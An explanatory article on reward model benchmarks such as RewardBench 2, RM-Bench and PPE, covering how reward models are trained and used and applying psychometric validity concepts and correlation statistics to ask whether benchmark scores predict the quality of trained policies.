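# Do reward model benchmarks predict the quality of the trained model?

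## What is a reward model benchmark, and what is its score used for?

A reward model scores answers to prompts. Developers use these scores to train a language model, called the policy. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the reward model usually learns from human judgements about which of two answers is better.

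A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and answers, with labels that mark which answers are better. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items on which the reward model gives its highest score to the answer labelled best. Running the benchmark doesn't require training a policy, so it takes little compute, and developers use the score to predict how good a policy trained with the reward model would be. Researchers disagree about how well it predicts this.

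### Learning to score from pairs

Reward models are trained on large collections of triples, each containing a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The preference may come from a person, an automatic check or another language model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models on two such collections, one of about 270,000 answer pairs labeled by OpenAI's GPT-4o and one of about 80,000 answer pairs from existing datasets. Each reward model starts as an ordinary language model, and training adapts it to output a single number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and answer $y$.

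To turn two such numbers into a prediction about a preference, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. The probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives the preferred answer a probability of about 0.82 of winning. Training minimises the loss $\log(1 + e^{r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}})$, which here is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70, and the training step would push much harder to raise the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. A score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, because the formula uses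 only the difference between scores. Adding ten to every score for a prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss.

Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write out a judgement before giving a verdict, and some of these only compare two answers side by side. Liu and Wang (2026) point out in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* that this complicates their use in training, because a comparison doesn't give either answer its own score.

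### Three uses of the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The policy does not change. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) does change the policy. It is a reinforcement learning method that updates the policy on answers it has just produced, raising the probability of those that scored better than expected. Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from sensible text, since any odd habit that happens to earn a high score will spread. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$, and the policy $\pi$ trains to maximise

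$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) term is the average increase in the log-probability of the policy's own answers since the start of training. Malik and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, so an answer whose log-probability has risen by 20 loses one point of reward. Several recent papers replace PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and rewards each by how it compares with the others.

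The third use of a reward model is to label data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on a fixed set of better and worse answers. The original form of DPO uses existing preference labels, so it needs no separate reward model. To create new labels, a developer has the policy write several answers to each prompt, scores them with the reward model, and pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. DPO then trains without the reward model, raising the probability of the high-scoring answer relative to the low-scoring one, with both again measured against the starting policy.

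In best-of-N sampling, the reward model chooses among answers from an unchanged policy. PPO uses the reward model's scores to update the policy, so the answers change during training, and late in training the reward model is rating text unlike anything in the benchmark's fixed set.

### From one item to a score

One mathematics question in RewardBench 2 is what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The answer labelled correct is "acute scalene", with the reasoning included. Three other answers are that the triangle is obtuse, and two of them are based on the claim that 80° is more than 90°.

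A reward model scores the four answers separately. For example, if the correct answer gets 1.8 and the wrong ones get 1.1, 0.9 and −0.4 (invented numbers), the item counts as a success. If one of the wrong answers had scored 1.9, the item would have counted as a failure, even if the correct answer outscored the other two. A reward model that scored at random would succeed on a quarter of such items, compared with half in a benchmark with two answers per prompt.

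Malik and colleagues report that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-scoring reward model in their table, has an accuracy of 77.6% on the mathematics items in RewardBench 2, which corresponds to success on 142 of 183 items. Its scores in the benchmark's six domains range from 66.3 to 98.4, and its overall score is their unweighted average, 84.1. Because the average ignores domain size, one item in the smallest domain (102 prompts) changes the overall score almost five times as much as one item in the largest (495).

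The smallest domain, Ties, has its own scoring rule. Its prompts have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), whose researchers built the benchmark, explains on the leaderboard that the score combines two tests. Every right answer must score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that gave "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0 would pass both tests. One that gave "red" 5.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0 would pass only the first, and a policy trained against it would gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than from "brown" to "green".

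### How the main benchmarks came about

Ai2 released RewardBench, the first reward model benchmark, in March 2024. Each of its 2,985 items has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and a reward model gets an item right if it scores the chosen answer higher. According to the abstract of *RewardBench*, its builders looked for pairs with a subtle but verifiable reason for the preference, such as a bug in a program or an incorrect fact. Ai2's launch post, also titled *RewardBench*, lists four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Much of the material came from existing tests of language models.

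RM-Bench, released later in 2024, keeps RewardBench's pool of prompts and varies the style of the answers. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models, reports that the benchmark has 1,327 prompts, of which 529 are mathematics, 228 code, 129 chat and 441 safety. For the chat items, the builders made the bad answer by adding factual errors to a good one from GPT-4o. They used unit tests to check the code answers and known solutions to check the mathematics answers. Right and wrong answers each come in three styles, from terse to long and heavily formatted, so each prompt has nine comparisons. The hardest comparisons pair a short correct answer with a long, well-presented wrong one.

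RMB's prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and a language model was used to decide which answers were better. Reward models can be scored on ordinary pairs of answers or on a best-of-N version, where they must rank one good answer above every answer in a list of worse ones. The best-of-N version is much harder. In *RM-OPD* (2026), a paper on training generative reward models, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 77.7% on pairs and 59.7% on best-of-N in RMB's safety and code domains.

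*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark built from human votes and automatically checked answers. Frick and colleagues distrusted labels from language models. They also distrusted rejected answers that had been spoiled on purpose, because a reward model never meets such artificial errors in real training. One half of PPE consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous language models. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover answers by 20 models in more than 121 languages. The other half has 2,555 prompts from five established tests, including the MATH problem set and the coding test MBPP Plus. Each prompt has 32 answers from a single language model, and an automatic check determines which are correct. Frick and colleagues removed most prompts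 on which fewer than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the answers were right. With 32 answers per prompt, they could also measure how the quality of the selected answer changes as the number of candidates grows. The quality falls when a reward model starts to pick answers that merely exploit its flaws.

RewardBench 2 followed in 2025 with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are real user queries that had not appeared in public before, a choice that Malik and colleagues made to keep the benchmark separate from the tests that later measure the policy. Apart from Ties, every item has one right answer among four. The six domains are:

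- Factuality (475 prompts): spotting errors of fact, often deep inside a long answer. Two language models had to agree on each label.
- Precise instruction following (160): constraints such as "Answer without the letter u", which a program can verify.
- Mathematics (183).
- Safety (450): refusing harmful requests and complying with acceptable ones.
- Focus (495): telling an answer to the question from an answer to a slightly different one.
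- Ties (102).

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. RewardBench 2 still ranks them in much the same order as other benchmarks do, at least when the reward models are alike. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.95 to 0.97 with those on RewardBench, RM-Bench and the correctness half of PPE, and at 0.89 with those on the half of PPE made of human votes.

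### Which reward models lead

In the launch post of March 2024, three of the top five on RewardBench were chat models trained with DPO, whose own probabilities can double as a reward. The field looks different now. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, published a comparison on RewardBench 2 in June 2026 that sorts reward models by kind. The best in each group were:

| Kind of reward model | Best in its group | RewardBench 2 |
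|---|---|---|
| Judge that follows a written procedure and calls on tools and rubrics as needed | Skill-RM (Qwen3.5-27B) | 85.0 |
| Scalar: outputs one number | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 |
| Rubric-based: checks an answer against explicit criteria | Auto-Rubric-Qwen3-32B | 82.3 |
| Judge with automatic verifiers | RewardAgent (Qwen3.5-27B) | 82.0 |
| General language model, prompted to judge | Qwen3.5-27B | 81.1 |
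| Generative, trained to reason before the verdict | RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.0 |

The top entry is Chen and colleagues' own system, and they also ran the tests for RewardAgent and RM-R1. If the items are independent, the standard error of a score of 84.1 is roughly one point, so the top entry's 0.9-point lead over the scalar model is weak evidence that it is better. The scalar model has 8 billion parameters, compared with the top entry's 27 billion, and needs only one pass per answer. It also led Malik and colleagues' table in 2025, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5.

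The comparison includes only two proprietary judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024 and both scoring near 65. The reasoning reward models at the bottom are built on older base models than Qwen3.5, so their low scores are poor evidence against the method. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which holds item-by-item results for 188 systems, lists the benchmark as not saturated.

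### Why developers want a forecast, and what they decide with it

The direct way to judge a reward model is to train a policy against it and test the policy. Frick and colleagues call this the gold standard but prohibitively expensive. The delay is as much of a problem as the expense, since every change to the reward model would have to wait for another full training run. Malik and colleagues, for example, tested 113 reward models with best-of-N but trained policies with PPO against only 17.

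Some training no longer needs a learned reward model because a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding, and developers can reward the policy for passing the check. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Diffusion Reward Models* that general-purpose training has no such check and still depends on learned reward models. Many requests combine requirements that a program can check with others that it can't. If a user asks for a vivid description in under 200 words, code can count the words, but a person or a model has to judge the vividness. Liu and Wang built their reward model for such requests, using a Python interpreter for the countable requirements and a language model's judgement for the rest.

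People who need a learned reward model can most obviously use the score to decide which finished model or checkpoint to download. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 led RewardBench when it came out, and *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists it as the most downloaded dedicated reward model among those it studied. This is consistent with people picking from the top of the leaderboard but does not prove it. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote RewardBench 2, endorses choosing by score when the reward model will select among sampled answers or filter training data. For PPO, he and his co-authors instead advise copying the top model's recipe, meaning its data and training settings, and applying it to one's own base model.

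Researchers also use benchmark scores to judge methods of training reward models. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter base on two data collections. The best model trained on the first collection scored 63.5, the best trained on the second scored 66.7, and the best trained on both scored 68.2. Eight of their eighteen best reward models were trained for two passes over the data, although the usual advice is to stop after one.

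Researchers perhaps most often use the score to decide whether a change to a reward model improved it. When Chen and colleagues pasted extra rubrics and reference material into their judge model's prompt, its average over three benchmarks fell from 83.9 to 81.0. When the model could fetch similar material as needed, the average rose to 86.2, and they attributed the gain to how the material was organised. A benchmark can settle such a question in an afternoon, without a series of training runs, provided that accuracy is the right thing to measure. Liu and Wang had reason to doubt that it is. When they further trained the part of their system that writes the criteria, with correct rankings as the reward, accuracy rose but the criteria moved further from those that experts had written.

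## What would it mean for such a benchmark to be valid?

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with tests of people. An employer can't watch every applicant work for a year, so they give a short test and hope that the high scorers will do well in the job. The test is valid for that purpose if the evidence supports that hope. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, supplied much of the vocabulary for discussing such evidence. They remark that an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. Similarly, a developer runs RewardBench 2 to learn which reward model will train the best policy, not because they care about the test questions themselves.

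### Validity belongs to a use of the score

Cronbach and Meehl thought it naive, in one sense, to ask whether a test is valid. "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," they wrote. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, restated his similar view from 1989 that validity is a property of the meaning of a score and the actions people base on it. A RewardBench 2 score might therefore be good grounds for choosing a reward model for best-of-N sampling but poor grounds for choosing one for PPO, so each use needs its own evidence.

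Kane (2013) turned this idea into a procedure in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) adapted it to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. The analyst states the intended inference, lists the conditions under which it would be sound, gathers evidence for and against each, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. Following Kane, Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the steps of the inference to the spans of a bridge, because one weak step can undermine the conclusion even if the others hold.

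Suppose a developer picks the reward model with the highest accuracy for a PPO run. The choice rests on roughly four assumptions:

1. Accuracy on the benchmark's items reflects accuracy on other items of the same kind.
2. Accuracy on items of that kind reflects accuracy on the answers that the policy will write during training.
3. A reward model that is more accurate on those answers trains a better policy.
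4. A policy that does better on the developer's final tests is better for the people who use it.

Benchmark builders mostly try to support the assumption about similar items by adding prompts, checking labels, and guarding against leakage, which is the presence of benchmark material in a reward model's training data. This work doesn't show that higher accuracy leads to a better policy, which is what much of the dispute over reward model benchmarks is about.

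The psychometrician Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that people have used "validity" for two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for what people do with it. This distinction is useful for reward models because a benchmark could accurately measure how often a reward model recognises the better answer, and the developer could still learn little from it about the trained policy. The usual terms for the two properties are construct validity (how far a score measures the quality it is said to measure) and predictive validity (how far it forecasts a later outcome).

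### What counts as evidence

For content validity, a benchmark's items must be a fair sample of the situations its users care about. Just under a tenth of RM-Bench's prompts are chat prompts, which is a bigger problem for a developer of a general chat assistant than for one who cares mainly about mathematics and safety. The answers must be representative too. Frick and colleagues' objection to deliberately spoiled answers concerns content validity, because a policy in training makes its own kinds of mistakes.

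Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same thing. Malik and colleagues found close agreement between RewardBench 2 and other benchmarks, which is evidence of convergent validity, but the strength of this evidence depends on how different the benchmarks are. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity on a continuum. Agreement between very similar methods shows that a measurement is reliable, or repeatable, while agreement between very different methods shows that it is valid. RM-Bench draws on RewardBench's pool of prompts, so a high correlation between those two would be closer to a test of reliability than of validity. The human votes in PPE differ more from RewardBench 2 in both prompts and labels, so the somewhat lower correlation there is probably more informative.

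A measure also needs discriminant validity: it shouldn't correlate too strongly with measures of something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic case is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its parts correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another and at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a test of general mental alertness, so it wasn't measuring a separate ability. One could run the same check on reward models using safety and mathematics scores from two unrelated benchmarks. If safety scores on one benchmark correlated as strongly with the other's mathematics scores as with its safety scores, they would be little evidence of safety in particular.

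Messick names two ways a score can go wrong, and both occur easily in this field. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out part of what it should measure, as when a benchmark for general assistants has no long conversations. Construct-irrelevant variance means something the test isn't meant to measure affects the score. For example, if the better answers in a benchmark tend to be longer, a reward model can gain accuracy just by preferring longer answers. RM-Bench's mix of styles guards against this.

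To test a benchmark's predictive validity, a researcher must score a set of reward models on it, train a policy against each, and correlate the scores with the measured quality of the policies. Cronbach and Meehl distinguish predictive validity from concurrent validity, where the researcher obtains the test score and the outcome at about the same time. Comparing benchmark accuracy with best-of-N results is closer to concurrent validity, since it requires no policy training between the two measurements.

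A benchmark score can predict final quality well and still add little to what the developer already knows, such as the size of the reward model and the base model it came from. Incremental validity is the improvement in prediction that the score brings over that information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that final quality correlates at 0.7 with size and at 0.6 with benchmark accuracy, and that size and accuracy correlate at 0.8. Size alone explains 49.0% of the variance in final quality. Adding benchmark accuracy raises that to only 49.4%, so the developer would gain almost nothing by running the benchmark.

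Kearns (2025) found in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that size predicts the benchmark performance of general language models so strongly that statistical estimates of their separate abilities tend to become proxies for size. The same may be true of reward models, since they start out as language models. But size can't fully explain their scores, because a small scalar model scored nearly as high as the much larger judge at the top of RewardBench 2.

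### One reward model, one data point

The usual summary of a predictive study is the validity coefficient, the correlation between predictor and criterion across a set of reward models. The predictor is the benchmark score $x$, and the criterion is the measured quality $y$ of the trained policy. For $n$ reward models,

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}.$$

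A coefficient of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means a straight line through the scores does not help predict quality.

The correlation is calculated across reward models, so each reward model contributes one point, however many items it has scored. For example, the correctness half of PPE contains 81,760 answers, but if a researcher uses it to test nine reward models and trains a policy with each, the sample size for the correlation is nine. More items would make the nine scores more precise, but they wouldn't show whether a tenth reward model would fit the same pattern.

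The statistician Ronald Fisher worked out how uncertain a correlation from a small sample is. His method first stretches the scale on which correlations lie,

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

because on the new scale the sampling error is close to a normal distribution with standard error $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. The 95% confidence interval runs from $z - 1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$ to $z + 1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and converting both ends back with $r = \tanh z$ gives an interval for the correlation. With nine reward models and an observed correlation of 0.5, $z$ is 0.549 and the standard error is 0.408. The ends of the interval are −0.251 and 1.349, which convert back to −0.25 and 0.87.

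The same calculation gives the other intervals in this table. The rows for 17 and 113 match Malik and colleagues' PPO and best-of-N tests, and the row for nine represents a small study.

| Number of reward models | Observed r = 0.2 | Observed r = 0.5 | Observed r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.54 to 0.76 | −0.25 to 0.87 | 0.29 to 0.96 |
| 17 | −0.31 to 0.62 | 0.03 to 0.79 | 0.52 to 0.92 |
| 113 | 0.02 to 0.37 | 0.35 to 0.63 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

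With nine reward models, an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with either a weak relationship or a nearly perfect one. If the observed correlation is 0.2, the true value could still be above 0.7, so the result doesn't show that the benchmark fails. Seventeen reward models are enough to tell a strong relationship from none, but not to tell a correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.9.

These intervals are probably too narrow for most studies of reward models. Fisher's formula assumes that the points are independent draws from a population, but researchers often train their reward models from a few base models on a few data collections, as Malik and colleagues did. If reward models with the same lineage get similar scores and train similar policies, 17 of them provide less information than 17 unrelated ones. The formula also assumes that the scores and outcomes follow a roughly bell-shaped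 joint distribution. With nine points, one very bad reward model can produce a high correlation, so a plot of the points is often more informative than the coefficient.

Messick says that small samples, unreliable or contaminated criteria and highly restricted score ranges sometimes force psychologists to forgo studies of prediction. In those cases, he allows them to rely more on other evidence, including evidence that the quality the test measures is relevant to the outcome. This advice is harder to follow with reward models because the dispute is about whether accuracy on fixed answers is relevant to training, and agreement among benchmarks can't settle it.

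### Noise makes the correlation look smaller

*Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes an early definition of validity as the correlation between test scores and "true" criterion scores. Nobody observes true quality, though, and benchmark scores contain some luck too. Random noise in either measure pulls the observed correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation. Its size depends on the reliability of each measure, which is the share of the variance between reward models that comes from real differences. If $\rho$ is the correlation that noise-free measures would show, and the reliabilities of the benchmark score and the outcome are $R_x$ and $R_y$, then on average

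$$r_{\text{observed}} = \rho\,\sqrt{R_x R_y}.$$

If the true correlation is 0.8, the benchmark's reliability is 0.9 and the outcome measure's reliability is 0.5, the observed correlation will be about $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.45} = 0.54$. A reader who saw only this figure might call the benchmark mediocre, although most of the drop from 0.8 comes from the researcher's unreliable measurement of the policies.

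Part of the noise in a benchmark score comes from the limited number of items. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. RewardBench 2 has 160 items on precise instruction following, so a reward model's score there has a standard error of 4.0 points at 50% accuracy and 3.2 points at 80%. Two reward models that differ by three points in that domain may well be equally good at it.

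How much this noise lowers reliability depends on how far apart the reward models are. If their true accuracies in the domain have a standard deviation of 10 points and the standard error is 4, the reliability is $100/(100+16) = 0.86$. If the standard deviation is only 4 points, the reliability is 0.5. The actual reliability should be somewhat higher in both cases, because every reward model is scored on the same items and an easy set raises all the scores together. This noise is usually small in a benchmark's overall score, which covers well over a thousand items. Generative reward models add another source of noise, since they may judge the same item differently when run twice.

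The outcome is usually noisier than the benchmark score. If a developer repeats a training run with the same reward model and changes only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the prompts and the sampling of answers, the final policy will differ somewhat. Suppose final test scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between policies trained against different reward models, and also 2 points between repeated runs with a single reward model. The outcome then has a reliability of 0.5, as in the example above. Averaging three runs per reward model would raise the reliability to 0.75 and the expected correlation from 0.54 to 0.66, but it would also triple the number of training runs in an already expensive study.

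Raters also add noise. If people cast 500 independent votes comparing a policy's answers with a fixed opponent's, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. More votes reduce that error, but they don't remove the effect of a preference the raters share, such as one for long answers. A shared preference shifts the results in a consistent direction, so the attenuation formula doesn't cover it. If the benchmark's labels reflect the same preference, the correlation can even be too high, which is a form of criterion contamination.

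Researchers can estimate the noise-free correlation by dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_x R_y}$, which corrects for noise in both the benchmark score and the outcome. For a developer, it makes sense to correct only for noise in the outcome, because the developer cares about real quality rather than the result of a single run but still has to choose with the noisy benchmark score. In the example, the relevant correlation is therefore $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.9} = 0.76$. The correction also doesn't make up for a small sample. If the observed 0.54 came from 17 reward models, its confidence interval would run from 0.08 to 0.81 before any correction.

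A low correlation can have other causes as well. Cronbach and Meehl say that an investigator whose prediction fails can conclude that the test doesn't measure what it should, that the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or that the experiment was a poor test of it. For a reward model benchmark, this could mean that the labels are bad, that accuracy isn't what matters for training, or that a poor choice of KL penalty spoiled every policy alike. Each problem needs a different fix, and the correlation alone doesn't show which problem is present.

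### Necessary, sufficient or in the right order

People who say that a benchmark "predicts" final quality may mean different things. They may mean that a high score is necessary, so that no reward model below some score trains a good policy, or that it is sufficient, so that every reward model above some score does. Or they may mean that the benchmark ranks reward models correctly, so that the higher-scoring of any two trains the better policy.

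A single validity coefficient can't distinguish these claims. Suppose 10 of 20 reward models score above 70 on a benchmark and 10 score below. In the first case, all 10 low scorers train weak policies, while 5 of the high scorers train strong policies and 5 train weak ones. A high score is then necessary but not sufficient for training a strong policy, and the correlation between the two is 0.58. In the second case, all 10 high scorers train strong policies and the low scorers split evenly. A high score is then sufficient but not necessary, and the correlation is again 0.58. A developer choosing between two of the reward models that score above 70 has a 50% chance of picking one that trains a strong policy in the first case, but would get a strong policy from either in the second.

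The claim that a benchmark preserves the ranking is the strongest of the three. If it holds without exception in a set of reward models, then for any standard of quality, some cutoff score separates the reward models that meet the standard from those that don't. Reaching that cutoff is therefore both necessary and sufficient for meeting the standard within that set. The reverse doesn't follow, because a benchmark could separate good reward models from bad ones perfectly and still order the good ones at random.

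Even a benchmark whose scores correlate strongly with outcomes can put many pairs of reward models in the wrong order. If scores and outcomes follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation $r$, the chance that the benchmark correctly orders two randomly chosen reward models is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. This is 67% for $r = 0.5$ and 80% for $r = 0.8$. The chance is lower for pairs with similar scores, which are the pairs a developer most often has to choose between.

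Which claim matters depends on the decision. A high score only needs to be necessary for a good trained model if developers use the benchmark to discard weak reward models before an expensive round of training runs. It must be sufficient if they skip those runs and use any high scorer. Picking the top model from a leaderboard, or keeping a change to a reward model because it gained a point, relies on the benchmark correctly ranking reward models that are already close. Correlations tend to shrink when the comparison covers only a narrow range, an effect called range restriction.

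Image recognition offers some reason to trust benchmark rankings. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, which researchers used for years to track progress in that field. When researchers rebuilt it with new images, existing models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet gives much stronger support to claims about which model is better than to claims about how often a model will be right. Developers choosing a reward model also need the order more than the exact level of quality. However, both ImageNet tests measured image classification, whereas a reward model benchmark ranks models by how well they judge finished answers, and that ranking has to hold when the models are used to train a policy.

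### How often benchmark papers check

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts coded each article for what the benchmark claimed to measure, how it measured this and what evidence the authors offered. The review covers language model benchmarks in general, so its percentages don't apply directly to reward model benchmarks.

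Of the articles, 53.4% presented some evidence of construct validity. The standard for this was fairly low, since an argument that the design captures users' intentions better than earlier designs could count. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar abilities, which is the minimum for convergent validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the models they scored.

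The category closest to predictive validity is whether an article compares its benchmark results with results from a more realistic setting. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of articles do, but the counts in their appendix suggest that only about 5% make an actual comparison. Reviewers answered "yes" for 23 benchmarks and "no" for 308, and marked another 119 as realistic in themselves. The 31.2% seems to combine the 23 with the 119.

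These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That disagreement is too small to explain the gap between 53% and 5%. Authors often argue that their benchmark measures the right thing, but they rarely check its scores against what happens in use. By that standard, Malik and colleagues' PPO runs were an unusually serious attempt at validation.

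## Do scores predict quality when the reward model only chooses among finished answers?

Benchmark scores mostly do predict quality in this setting, according to the largest study so far. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from Ai2 trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, to write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests. The tests cover mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), programming (HumanEval+), reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard), factual questions (PopQA), instructions that a program can check (IFEval) and open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2). For each of 113 reward models, they graded only the answer to each prompt that the reward model scored highest.

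Across 113 reward models, the average result on the seven tests had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. Fisher's method gives a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.91, which is probably too narrow because some of the reward models share a lineage. If the two measures follow a bivariate normal distribution, as assumed before, the benchmark would correctly order about 84% of randomly chosen pairs of reward models. The models' scores covered a wide range, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

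Some of the mistakes are large. Malik and colleagues list individual results for 17 of their reward models. One with a benchmark score of 67.1 averaged 50.0 on the seven tests, while another that scored 60.0 on the benchmark averaged 53.6.

### Which domains carry the forecast

Of the benchmark's six domains, Factuality correlated most strongly with the average result. Malik and colleagues find this encouraging because the ability to spot false claims helps with many tasks. Scores on the mathematics domain predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ especially well. Focus and Ties correlated more weakly with the results, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the choice of tests, since none of the seven directly measures those skills.

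This pattern probably explains part of the reversal above. The reward model that scored 67.1 was trained only on the 80,000 existing pairs, and the one that scored 60.0 only on the pairs that GPT-4o labelled. Both started from Tulu 3 8B SFT. Among reward models that started there, the best one trained on the existing pairs scored 93.7 on Focus and 62.9 on Factuality, while the best one trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 71.3 and 74.3. A very high Focus score raises the benchmark average but does little to improve results on the seven tests. A developer with a particular use in mind may therefore learn more from the relevant domain scores than from the overall score.

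IFEval and PopQA results correlated more weakly with the benchmark. They also correlated more weakly with the other tests, so Malik and colleagues suggest that these two tests have less in common with other skills. That is plausible, but PopQA's weaker correlation may have another cause. If the generator either knows a fact or doesn't, its 16 answers will often be all correct or all wrong, and then the reward model's choice makes no difference.

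### Why the generator had to be weak

The same problem affected the choice of generator. Malik and colleagues also tried three stronger models, Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and found them too good for the experiment. More of their 16 answers were right, so the reward model's choice mattered less. Results on the different tests also stopped correlating with one another, although those correlations were high for the weaker generator.

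A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a test has 200 prompts, and a weak generator gives both right and wrong answers to 100 of them, while a strong generator does so for only 20. The reward models can differ only on these mixed prompts. Suppose also that their true success rates there have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The sampling error is then 5 points with 100 mixed prompts and 11.2 points with 20, so the reliability of the outcome is 0.80 with the weak generator and 0.44 with the strong one. A noise-free correlation of 0.9 would appear as 0.80 and 0.60 respectively, even though the benchmark and the reward models are the same.

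*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), a paper on reward models for reasoning, reports that best-of-N results levelled off at a small N for every scoring method when Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated the answers. With the weaker MetaMath-Mistral-7B, results kept rising as N grew, because more samples made it more likely that at least one answer was right. That likelihood is an upper limit on the accuracy any reward model can reach by choosing among the answers.

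Malik and colleagues reasonably picked a generator that reveals differences between reward models, but their figure of 0.87 therefore applies to favourable conditions. The generators they rejected as too strong were 2024 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and many developers now work with much stronger ones. On prompts that such a model nearly always gets right, the choice of reward model hardly affects best-of-N results, so a poor forecast does little harm.

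The choice still matters on prompts where even a strong model gives mixed answers. The 0.87 is weaker evidence there, because a strong model's wrong answers may be more convincing than those of Tulu 3 8B SFT, and a reward model that catches the cruder errors could miss the more convincing ones. A developer in this position should repeat the experiment with their own policy, using prompts on which its answers vary, as Frick and colleagues did for PPE.

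### Two smaller checks

In an earlier check for their *RMB* benchmark, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had scalar reward models choose among five answers and graded the choices on MixEval-Hard, Arena-Hard and the safety test AdvBench. In one version a single model wrote all five answers, and in the other five different models wrote one each. They matched the generators to each test's difficulty because they too had seen that a mismatch could make the answers indistinguishable.

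Rankings on RMB correlated positively with the results, and its best-of-N items generally predicted them better than its pairs did. Rankings on the first RewardBench correlated poorly. However, RMB's leaderboard lists only eight scalar reward models, so each correlation probably rests on about eight points. With so few, even a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.94. The check supports a positive link in models from 2024, but it is too small to establish how strong the link is or which benchmark predicts better.

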